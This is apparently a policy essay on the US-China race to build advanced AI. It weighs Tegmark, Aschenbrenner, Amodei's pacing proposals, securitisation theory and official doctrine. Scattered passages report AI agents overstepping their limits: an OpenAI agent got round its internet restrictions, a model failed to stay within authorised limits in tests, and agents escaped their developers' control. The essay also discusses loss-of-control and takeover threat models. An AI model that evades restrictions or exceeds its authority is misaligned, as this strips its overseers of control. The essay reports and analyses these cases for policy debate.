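### Would the winner control its AI?

The physicist Max Tegmark rejects the assumption that anyone could win. In *The Hopium Wars*, his October 2024 reply to Amodei, he argues that the entente strategy would start a "suicide race", which, unlike an arms race, leaves both sides worse off as soon as either builds AGI. He thinks companies will probably build AGI before anyone knows how to control it. He also thinks that an American attempt to win virtually guarantees a Chinese one, and that both sides would then cut corners.

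Tegmark would instead go "full steam ahead" with tool AI, which people can control and use for specific goals. Governments would approve AI products under safety standards, as they do with medicines. A company that wanted to build AGI would have to give a numerical guarantee of safety, just as the makers of jet engines and nuclear reactors must show that their failure rates are very low. He expects the United States and China to adopt such standards separately, out of self-interest, and then press other countries to follow. He thinks it would be worth waiting another couple of decades for AGI if necessary.

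If Tegmark is right about control, an autocrat who won the race would also lose control of the AI, so there would be no permanent dictatorship to fear. But his argument requires loss of control to be more than a serious possibility. If the chance is one in ten, the winner will usually keep control, and it matters who the winner is. Amodei replied to this kind of argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that he believes AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Neither Amodei nor Tegmark can demonstrate that his own estimate is right.

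The tool AI strategy also depends on China following it. A reader of the essay replied that the winning move is "agreement", not refusing to play. National standards might lead to an agreement, but the United States couldn't use them to find out what was happening inside a Chinese military datacentre. Tools have also become harder to distinguish from AGI, since companies now use coding systems to help build the next generation of AI.

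### A prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma?

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in "The Manhattan Trap" (2025) that the case for racing undermines itself. That case assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage and that governments understand this. But then a government about to lose the race might start a war to prevent it. Racing would also leave both sides less time to make AI controllable, and the winner's own democracy might not survive such a concentration of power.

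They also think racers have misidentified the game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side most wants both to hold back, but races if it expects the other to race. These invented values show what one government would get in a trust dilemma:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

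If the government thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better if *p* is above one half. But if racing while the rival holds back were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be better at every value of *p*, and the government would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

Which game applies depends on whether a government would rather win alone or have everyone hold back. A government that feared losing control of AI would probably choose restraint, while one that trusted its engineers and wanted to dominate might not. Two governments could also disagree about which game they were in. Even in a trust dilemma, governments that both want restraint will race if neither trusts the other. Katzke and Futerman therefore give a strong reason to look for ways to verify a rival's behaviour, but a weaker reason to expect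 restraint without verification.

### Would rivals let the leader win?

A rival might attack the leader's datacentres before its lead became decisive. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". A state close to AI dominance would threaten its rivals' survival, so they would sabotage its project, perhaps starting with covert cyberattacks on its training runs and bombing its datacentres if those failed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this threat could deter states from seeking dominance, though they also want the United States to stay competitive and make more of its own chips.

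Aschenbrenner partly agrees. He writes in a footnote that he expects a "big incentive" to disable an enemy's computing clusters before the enemy pulls irreversibly ahead. This is awkward for his strategy, because a lead large enough to be safe could also provoke an attack.

Sabotage may be a poor deterrent, however. A rival would have to know that the leader was close to winning, find enough of its datacentres and be ready to risk war. Software improvements would be hard to see from outside, and if the rival wrongly believed the leader was about to win, it could start a war by mistake. If sabotage did work reliably, it would also stop an autocracy from winning, so the United States would have less reason to race.

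In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the self-interested case for racing. They doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers. They also think a race would make nuclear war more likely and leave too little time for safety research, while cooperation, perhaps supported by deterrence, could bring most of the promised benefits at much lower risk. Supporters of a race can answer that cooperation may fail, whereas a lead would still protect the country that held it. That answer is strongest for a modest lead, because a larger one would be more likely to frighten rivals into the attack that Hendrycks and his colleagues describe.

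### Do leaders spend their lead on safety?

The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. Fear that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb first was a main reason for starting it. By the end of 1944, American investigators had found evidence that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but its leaders did not slow down, despite their huge lead over the original rival. The case is an imperfect test because the United States was still fighting Japan.

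Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company dropped this pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This closely follows the argument for keeping a lead, since a company that is barely ahead gains little safety by letting a less careful one pass it. But the competitor could be OpenAI, and then a policy that makes sense against a dictatorship would let two American companies rush because of each other.

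Both companies did slow down that summer:

- OpenAI paused part of the reinforcement learning (training by reward) for its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).
- Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations and paused riskier training environments for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).
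- In September OpenAI paused other training, and all use of tools, by its most capable models after an agent got round its internet restrictions, the Press Trust of India reported. It then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests, according to Reuters.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that such setbacks delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and reports that the company notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents.

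The pauses are evidence that close competitors can sometimes slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic were close competitors, and China was only months behind. But the companies mostly paused after something had gone wrong, and for weeks at a time. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on a leader giving up six months of its lead before a disaster, while it still looks as if nothing will happen.

### *We Must Pace the Frontier*

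In September 2026 Amodei asked the industry for that kind of advance caution. He was convinced partly by the Hugging Face attack and partly by recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. He wrote that this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. Under the pacing he proposed, companies would continue training but take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

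The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists what he wants to do with the time. It would go into running AI development more competently, aligning models with human values, studying what happens inside them, and testing them. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
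2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help.
3. Democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can check compliance.

The evaluators would work much like the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), they would have desks, badges and company computers, and could talk directly to employees. They could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not findings that merely made it look bad.

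The second step needs an exemption from American competition law, which might otherwise stop rivals from agreeing to slow down. The third step could include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei compares such a limit to the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles and considers it barely possible.

According to Kumari, Amodei also acknowledges that the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down on their own, and that a slowdown must not let China overtake. Puel (2026), introducing *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, asks whether Amodei is changing his doctrine. Amodei still wants democracies to stay ahead and still supports export controls, so his doctrine isn't changing on this point.

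A country that slows down alone can delay its work by no more than the length of its lead before a rival catches up. If China kept its present speed and American companies worked at half theirs, a seven-month lead would last 14 months. At 80 per cent of full speed, it would last 35 months. In both cases, the United States would be seven months behind its original schedule when China drew level. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two". To get that much time without being overtaken, democracies would have to hold China back or persuade it to slow down too.

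### What a slowdown would cost

China might slow down without agreeing to anything, because Chinese companies would have less to copy if American progress slowed. ChinaTalk compares them to cyclists who ride behind the leader and face less wind. It cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. That alone should give the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months, but Chinese companies recover about half of it by training their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation).

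Computing power also brings diminishing returns. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings. If that advantage is worth 13 months and each doubling counts equally, giving up half of American computing power would shorten the lead by a quarter of the 13 months, or a little over three months. That is about half the present lead, which fits ChinaTalk's conclusion that limits on computing power would reduce the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it.

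Another policy would let companies keep developing AI but require them to hold back new models for testing. If Chinese companies gain six months by copying American models, a six-month delay in American releases might leave the gap between the two countries almost unchanged. But the delay would not slow development inside the companies, which is the main focus of Amodei's worry about recursive self-improvement.

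Parrack argues that the main American advantage over China is computing power rather than a few months of research. He estimates that the United States has nine times as much. He thinks a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart and could do research about 1.9 times as fast, so it could spend some of its capacity on safety and still keep up. Even if American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies. A slower pace would also give laboratories time to protect themselves from spies, who could otherwise wipe out a lead overnight.

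These estimates are rough. China could concentrate its computing power in one project, and ChinaTalk admits that evidence about distillation is scarce. Better protection against copying would lengthen the American lead, but China would then slow less when the United States did. Parrack's nine-to-one advantage would matter less if Aschenbrenner were right that the first superintelligence could disable a rival before AI was in use throughout the economy. Still, the estimates don't support the belief that any slowdown would give China the lead.

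### Objections from both sides

Those who want to keep racing think the slowdown plan is naive. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with Trump that whoever wins AI wins. This is a serious objection to a long slowdown by the United States alone. It is a weaker objection to a slowdown that ends before China catches up, and Amodei has ruled out a longer one.

Other critics think Amodei promised too little. Infobae points out that the only thing Anthropic committed to do on its own was let others watch, while any slowdown depends on companies and governments it doesn't control. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all. He notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to list its shares when Amodei called for everyone to slow down, and that a slowdown would make it harder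 for others to catch up. Amodei could be sincere and still propose rules that suit Anthropic.

In his November sequel, Amodei partly answers Karpf by asking for laws that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and outside evaluators. The laws would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and control the pace of the most advanced AI. Anthropic had by then started working with evaluators. But Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

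In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the United States can restrain China in other ways and has room for reasonable precautions. He objects to what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", Anthropic's strategy of leading the industry so that others copy its safety practices. Amodei admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic makes other companies race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that those practices are still far from adequate.

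### An agreement with China

If China agreed to slow down too, the United States could take longer without falling behind. But Aschenbrenner fears that either side could break such an agreement and win within months. By contrast, he writes, nuclear arms control worked in the 1980s because both sides kept thousands of weapons, so neither could win by secretly building a few more. An agreement on AI would have to reveal cheating quickly enough for the other side to respond, and yearly inspections would not do that if three months could be decisive.

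Large training runs are easier to check than small ones because they need many chips and a lot of electricity. In "What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?" (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a copy of the model they are training. The developer would keep records of how it trained the model, and inspectors would check them against the saved copies. Governments would also track chips to prevent anyone from building a secret stockpile. Smuggling has already made tracking harder, and China is making more of its own chips.

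The first SALT agreement, in 1972, froze the number of long-range missile launchers, which satellites could count. It didn't limit how many warheads each missile carried, and the United States and the Soviet Union went on adding warheads. A cap on computing power could fail in the same way if companies found methods that needed less of it. A limit on recursive self-improvement would address the danger more directly, but inspectors would need to see what AI systems were doing inside the laboratories.

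Each side could also learn from inspections how close its rival was, which makes a race more dangerous in the model by Armstrong and his colleagues. Inspectors might reduce that problem by reporting only whether each country had followed the rules.

The American and Chinese governments have begun with smaller steps. Their officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After Trump met Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. The Express Tribune reported that China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". In his November essay Amodei welcomed the reporting channel, which would be useful if a swarm of AI agents from one country attacked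 computers in the other.

A hotline doesn't require either country to slow down or admit inspectors. Washington and Moscow set up theirs in 1963 and took another nine years to sign the first SALT agreement. Amodei thinks governments have far less time than that, so it matters that the evidence from ChinaTalk and Parrack suggests the United States could begin to slow down before reaching an agreement.

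### Excuses and political uses

Fear of an autocratic victory is a good reason for democracies to stay ahead of China, mainly by limiting its access to chips, and to use some of the lead to work on safety. It is a good reason to go as fast as possible only if China is about to overtake the United States and an American victory would leave people in control of AI. A government that raced anyway might still have an excuse if its fear was reasonable, it had looked for safer options, and it had not provoked its rival.

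Companies have less of an excuse for racing. Alberto thinks in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the most advanced AI and that others will struggle to catch them. If Anthropic releases a model early to beat OpenAI by three weeks, it can't blame a Chinese company that is months behind both. Competition law gives companies a better excuse for failing to agree on a slower pace, but it doesn't stop a single company from delaying its own model.

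The fear can also make a race politically easier even when it does not justify one. In *The AGI Mythology*, the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the industry, argues that talk of AGI makes the industry's present course look inevitable and essential to American dominance. People who believe that will find it hard to support any law that might slow the companies down. Trump relied on much the same idea as Amodei's "existential imperative" when he rejected Amodei's slowdown in September. But fear of China can also help people who want more caution. Parrack argues for a slower pace on national security grounds, partly because it would give American laboratories time to secure themselves against Chinese spies.

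## How the essays resemble state security doctrine

Years before Amodei, Altman and Aschenbrenner wrote their essays, American officials were arguing that their country must lead in AI. The essays and the official documents name the same rival and many of the same remedies, and some of the same people have worked on both sides. But most of the officials have said much less about losing control of AI.

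### Securitisation

Political scientists use the word securitisation for presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Securitisation requires:

- a speaker whom people take seriously
- something under threat, such as a state or a way of life
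- a danger to its existence
- an extraordinary measure against the danger
- an audience that accepts the measure

In the spring of 2020, for example, many governments warned that a new virus could overwhelm hospitals, and most people agreed to stay at home for weeks. If they had refused, the governments would only have attempted securitisation. The theory explains how people come to treat something as a matter of survival, but not whether they are right to. Buzan and his colleagues were wary of securitisation even when the danger was real, because an emergency cuts debate short.

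Nathan Sears applied the theory to threats against all of humanity in his doctoral thesis, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023). His ten cases include atomic energy, biological weapons, the ozone hole and AI. Some speakers asked every country to show restraint to protect humanity, while others asked for strength against rivals to protect their own nation. Sears found that the great powers failed to deal with the common danger when the second group won the argument.

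Loss of control is a danger to humanity in this sense, since it threatens Chinese leaders as much as American ones. Authoritarian supremacy is harder to classify, because a permanent world dictatorship would harm everyone, including the Chinese people, yet the essays' remedy is still strength against a rival.

### A passage from each writer

Aschenbrenner fits the theory most closely. In *Situational Awareness* he writes that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that "the United States must win". He wants to protect the United States and, beyond it, the free world. The danger he sees is that China builds superintelligence first, and the extraordinary measure he proposes is a government project. By one critic's count, he uses "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times.

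In his exercise with the national security adviser, Amodei thinks a competent official would call the country of geniuses possibly the most serious national security threat ever. Quartz wrote that *The Adolescence of Technology* "scans like a threat assessment". But the threat here is the country of geniuses itself, whoever owns it, and Amodei doesn't say which state the adviser works for, so a Chinese official could use the same exercise to assess a datacentre in Texas. Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei speaks for humanity and describes a rite of passage that will "test who we are as a species", a line quoted by Axios.

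The measures Amodei proposed in January 2026 are aimed more at protecting the nation, because the disclosure laws he wanted against misaligned AI are ordinary politics. He did not ask for an extraordinary measure against loss of control until September.

Altman also used the language of survival in his July 2024 article, but most of the measures he proposed were ordinary industrial policy. A year earlier, he had made the much more unusual request for international inspections of AI projects. Over that year, his warning came to focus more on the nation, and a government could more easily grant what he asked for.

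### Does the warning help create the race?

Gideon Futerman, who later co-wrote "The Manhattan Trap", argued in "Against Aschenbrenner" (2024) that Aschenbrenner helps to bring about the dangerous world he describes. Futerman's premise is that people decide what counts as a security matter, and that they don't decide by counting deaths. If air pollution from a power station near the border kills ten people a year in the next country, nobody expects that country to bomb the power station, but if a missile from the same place kills five, bombing the launch site becomes a real possibility.

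Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to require an enormous and very expensive project. Futerman thinks a government would pay for it only if it believed the nation's survival was at stake, which is what Aschenbrenner is trying to make it believe. Without that belief, AGI might take much longer, and governments would have more time to reach an agreement.

Futerman also doubts that a government could use its lead for safety, because after convincing the country that survival depended on winning, it would have to persuade the country to relax. Security officials can also keep believing they are in a race after they have won it. In the late 1950s, many Americans feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, although the United States was ahead.

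The argument about money looks weaker than it did in 2024. American companies have invested heavily in datacentres for commercial reasons, without waiting for a government project. They would race each other even without fear of China, though a government's refusal to slow them down may well depend on that fear.

Sears's cases don't prove that different language would have produced better results either. The United States and the Soviet Union already distrusted each other in 1946, so their rivalry may have caused both the nationalist language and the failure to control atomic energy. The ozone treaty succeeded partly because chemical companies could make substitutes for the gases that damaged the ozone layer. Nuclear non-proliferation served the superpowers' own interests as well as humanity's.

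Aschenbrenner's defenders can reply that somebody has to name a real threat. If China would seek superintelligence whatever American essayists wrote, silence would only make American laboratories easier to steal from. This reply is sound to the extent that the threat is real, but the evidence that Chinese companies copy American models is much stronger than the evidence that Beijing is racing to superintelligence. Writers can also name a threat without treating it as an emergency. Futerman himself accepts better cybersecurity and limits on the spread of model weights, which governments can adopt through normal politics.

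### What American officials have written

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created and Eric Schmidt chaired, published its final report in March 2021. The commission warned that China could overtake the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade. According to Transformer, it wanted a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties between the military and AI companies, and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. Its concerns about control were mainly about unreliable weapons and accidental escalation. It wanted the United States to affirm that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China.

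President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 came closer to covering both dangers. He told the armed forces and intelligence services to adopt AI faster, within limits, and wanted American laboratories better protected against spies. He also ordered tests of whether new models could carry out malicious actions autonomously or automate the development of other dangerous models.

A month later the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire AGI. The recommendation didn't require anyone to show first that they could control AGI.

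The Trump administration has put the AI race first. In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance warned that authoritarian regimes wanted to use AI to control their citizens, and that working with them would chain other countries to an authoritarian master, as Trend's *Čína sa ohradila voči politizácii technológií a obchodu* reports. In the same speech he dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins by declaring a race for "global dominance". The plan also supports research into how models work and how to control them, but on the grounds that unpredictable AI is hard to use where lives are at stake, which treats poor control as a reliability problem for the user rather than a danger to humanity.

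In September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with a different emphasis. The companies agreed to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models and to keep them from hacking other systems in unintended ways, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

| Text | Under threat | Main remedy | Loss of control |
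|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | United States and the free world | Government project | Yes, as a problem that a lead gives time to solve |
| Altman, July 2024 | Democratic AI | Infrastructure, security and a US-led coalition | Not a main theme |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Democracies and humanity | Chip controls and disclosure laws | Yes, as the first of five risks |
| National Security Commission on AI, March 2021 | American security and prosperity | Military AI, research money and export controls | Mainly as unreliable or accidental military use |
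| Biden's memorandum, October 2024 | National security and democratic values | Faster adoption with limits and testing | Partly, through tests of autonomous behaviour |
| US-China commission, November 2024 | American position against China | AI Manhattan Project | Not in the recommendation |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | American dominance | Less regulation, more datacentres and AI exports | As a reliability problem |
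| Trump's reply to Amodei, September 2026 | American lead over China | Keep going | No |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Americans and the world | Voluntary controls and audits | Yes, as alignment and unintended hacking |

The officials share the essayists' view of China and their interest in military adoption of AI, and most want to restrict China's access to chips or the tools for making them. Besides differing from the essayists on loss of control, the officials say little about a dictatorship that could never end, and instead fear losing influence, markets or a war. A government can therefore adopt the essays' strategy without accepting their argument for treating authoritarian supremacy as comparable to losing control of AI.

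### The Chinese mirror image

Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an article on AI in the journal of the country's internet regulator on the same weekend in September 2026 as Amodei's essay. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that the first of his six major risks is that AI directly threatens China's "political security, institutional security, and ideological security", meaning the party's rule. He said the threat comes from foreign spies and from "hostile forces" that use AI to spread rumours. He named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, though he didn't claim that anyone had used either against China.

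Chen's remedies also resemble the American ones. He calls AI a new arena for "strategic rivalry among major powers" and wants China to mobilise the whole nation's resources and rely on itself (*2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, translated by Cowhig). He also warned that countries ahead in AI may use national security as a reason to restrict technology and monopolise standards, according to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). In his account, American export controls are therefore part of the threat China must protect itself from, and China's efforts to make its own chips in turn give Americans a reason to tighten those controls.

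Chen and Amodei each worry about the other side using some of the same AI tools. Amodei worries that autocrats will use AI propaganda on their own people, while Chen worries that foreigners will use it on the Chinese. Amodei has given Chen some grounds for worry by proposing to provide AI services that autocrats can't block and to use AI to disrupt autocracies from the inside. Chen doesn't mention those proposals, and he could have the same worry without having read them, since the party's fear of foreign subversion is much older than AI.

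Chen did not discuss existential risk or the need to slow down, according to an AFP report in Shorouk News' *رئيس الاستخبارات الصينية يحذر*. Digi24's *Șeful spionilor chinezi avertizează că IA poate fi o amenințare directă* reports that Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, told the New York Times that Beijing saw the coming safety talks as an adversary would, not as a shared humanitarian mission.

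Chinese diplomats use different language abroad. In September 2025 Vice-Minister Ma Zhaoxu told the UN Security Council that countries must "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to CoinGeek's *China pushes global action on AI, lethal autonomous weapons*. He was speaking mainly about autonomous weapons, and he also opposed "unilateralism and protectionism" in the speech, so he was partly using the appeal to humanity to criticize American policy. American negotiators can still cite his statement as a public promise.

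### How the ideas travel

The best-documented links between the essays and the government are personal connections. Jason Matheny served on the National Security Commission on AI and worked with Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre in Washington. All three held posts in the Biden White House. Transformer, citing WIRED, attributes key work on the October 2022 chip controls to this group. Matheny went on to run RAND, and Amodei credits a RAND draft for the name of his entente strategy. Chhabra became Anthropic's head of national security.

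In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee in December 2025, Chhabra (2025) said that chips and the tools to make them were the most important factor the United States could control. He said that the CCP wanted "run-the-table dominance" rather than coexistence, and criticised the Biden administration, in which he had served, for not acting decisively or quickly enough. He divided the competition into three parts: building the best models, spreading them around the world, and using them in the economy and the security services. None of these parts is about keeping AI under control, although he was speaking for a company whose chief executive says he founded it partly to reduce the risk of losing that control.

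Contractors have used the same argument. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company received a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. The data company Palantir, whose chief executive says that either America or its adversaries will "own AI", won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The companies sought government money and received it, but these figures don't show how much the Pentagon would have spent anyway. It also had its own reasons to spend, because it saw China investing in AI.

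Foundation funding connects some of the same institutions. Open Philanthropy, which concentrates on catastrophic risks, funded CSET, RAND and a scheme that placed AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies. Its founder later joined Anthropic. Open Philanthropy is also the main funder of Transformer, which discloses this. Transformer's investigation is more credible on this point because it is partly a criticism of the publication's own backer.

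Dates help to show whether the essays and government policy influenced each other or are only similar. The National Security Commission recommended controls on chip-making equipment in 2021, the government greatly expanded them in 2022, and Amodei defended them in 2025, so the government came first on this policy. Biden ordered work on his memorandum a year before he signed it, so it cannot have originated with *Machines of Loving Grace*, which was published the month he signed.

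The call for an AI Manhattan Project is more likely to reflect Aschenbrenner's influence, because it came five months after he had predicted one. But Jacob Helberg, the commissioner who explained the idea to Reuters, was an adviser to Palantir's chief executive and may have had other sources. Many Americans also think first of the Manhattan Project when they want a large, urgent scientific programme. Drafts or a commissioner's own account could show whether the idea came from Aschenbrenner.

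Company evidence may also enter official documents. The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the FBI and two other agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy Claude and GPT. Anthropic had made its own accusations of copying seven months earlier. The agencies may have relied on the companies' records, found evidence of their own, or done both. Their advisory is independent confirmation only to the extent that it rests on evidence they found themselves.

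### Interest and sincerity

People in the industry have drawn opposite conclusions from the same threat. Anthropic uses competition with China to argue for stricter chip controls, while David Sacks used it to argue for the chip sales that Nvidia wanted. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that strict rules on facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones, and the investor Marc Andreessen has used the danger of Chinese dominance to oppose AI safety regulation. In each case the remedy suits a business the speaker is connected to or sympathises with, which is a good reason to examine the remedies separately from the threat.

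Someone can profit from a belief and hold it sincerely, and people often choose their business because of what they already believe. So a financial interest in these claims isn't evidence that Amodei, Altman or Aschenbrenner is lying. Aschenbrenner's fund now manages over $1.5 billion, according to Transformer, and buys shares in energy, chips and datacentres, which is what an investor who believed his essay would do.

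Better evidence of insincerity would be a private statement that contradicted the public one, or a refusal to give up anything for the stated belief. Chhabra told the senators that in September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies anywhere whose majority owners are in China or other restricted countries. Anthropic loses revenue from the ban, though the ban also makes Claude harder to copy. Karpf's criticism doesn't depend on Amodei being insincere. He wants people to take Amodei's writing just seriously enough to stop trusting him with so much power.

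### Washington and Beijing answer Amodei

Amodei called for a slowdown but also warned that a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger for the United States and the world". Trump responded the next day that whoever wins AI wins, and said the United States was ahead of China, according to The Korea Times. In securitisation theory's terms, Trump was the most important member of the audience, and he accepted the national threat but rejected the slowdown, which was meant to address the common threat. Amodei hadn't persuaded Trump that there was a race, since Trump's own plan had announced it 14 months earlier.

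Trump later made some concessions on safety at home. The accord he signed on 29 September, 17 days after the essay, provides for internal controls, an oversight team inside each company, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets no common testing method and appoints no government auditor. In November Amodei wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Anthropic signed it, so some influence is likely, but the accord doesn't limit the pace of development. A few days after his summit with Xi, Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026), even though the two governments had just agreed to keep talking about AI.

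The essays' vocabulary has spread further than their argument. On the day he signed the accord, Trump ordered the government to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allowed. His order uses the term for ordinary software as well as for the far more capable systems that Altman and Aschenbrenner mean.

Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt AI governance and serve nobody. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Alberto quotes the newspaper's accusation that Amodei wanted to exclude China from AI governance and protect an American monopoly. Neither Guo nor the newspaper addressed Amodei's evidence that AI agents had already escaped their developers' control.

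Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American organisation, put the Chinese objection more usefully. She asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States wanted it from China while denying China computing power. According to Kumari, Amodei's answer is to start with agreements that neither side could gain an existential military advantage by breaking. These might ban certain dangerous uses of AI, require tests of models for acute risks or set up an international standards body. China could sign all of them while the chip controls stayed in place. It would be harder to persuade China to accept a limit on the speed of AI development from a country that was also trying to extend its lead.

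### What threat language does to support for cooperation

Lorenzo Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, thinks Amodei hinders his own plan with the language he uses. Falcucci's letter to the Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public more reluctant to cooperate with it against a common threat. Falcucci accepts that the study didn't cover political leaders. He would rather start from what both countries stand to lose, as negotiators did in the SALT talks.

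Calling a country undemocratic can change what people are willing to do to it. In "Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace" (2013), Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks asked British and American respondents about a country that was developing nuclear weapons, telling some that it was a democracy and others that it was not. In both the British and American samples, support for attacking its nuclear sites was more than ten percentage points higher when the country was not a democracy. The experiment did not measure support for a treaty, and the description of the regime may have given respondents real information about the danger.

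Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested arguments about AI in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), a survey of 2,000 Americans. Some respondents read that the United States should stay ahead of China, some read about the risks of an arms race, and others read an appeal to common humanity. Those who read about arms race risks agreed more strongly with cooperating with China than with investing more in military AI. But across the whole survey, answers to those two questions were almost unrelated, so people who wanted to keep up with China were not much less willing to cooperate with it.
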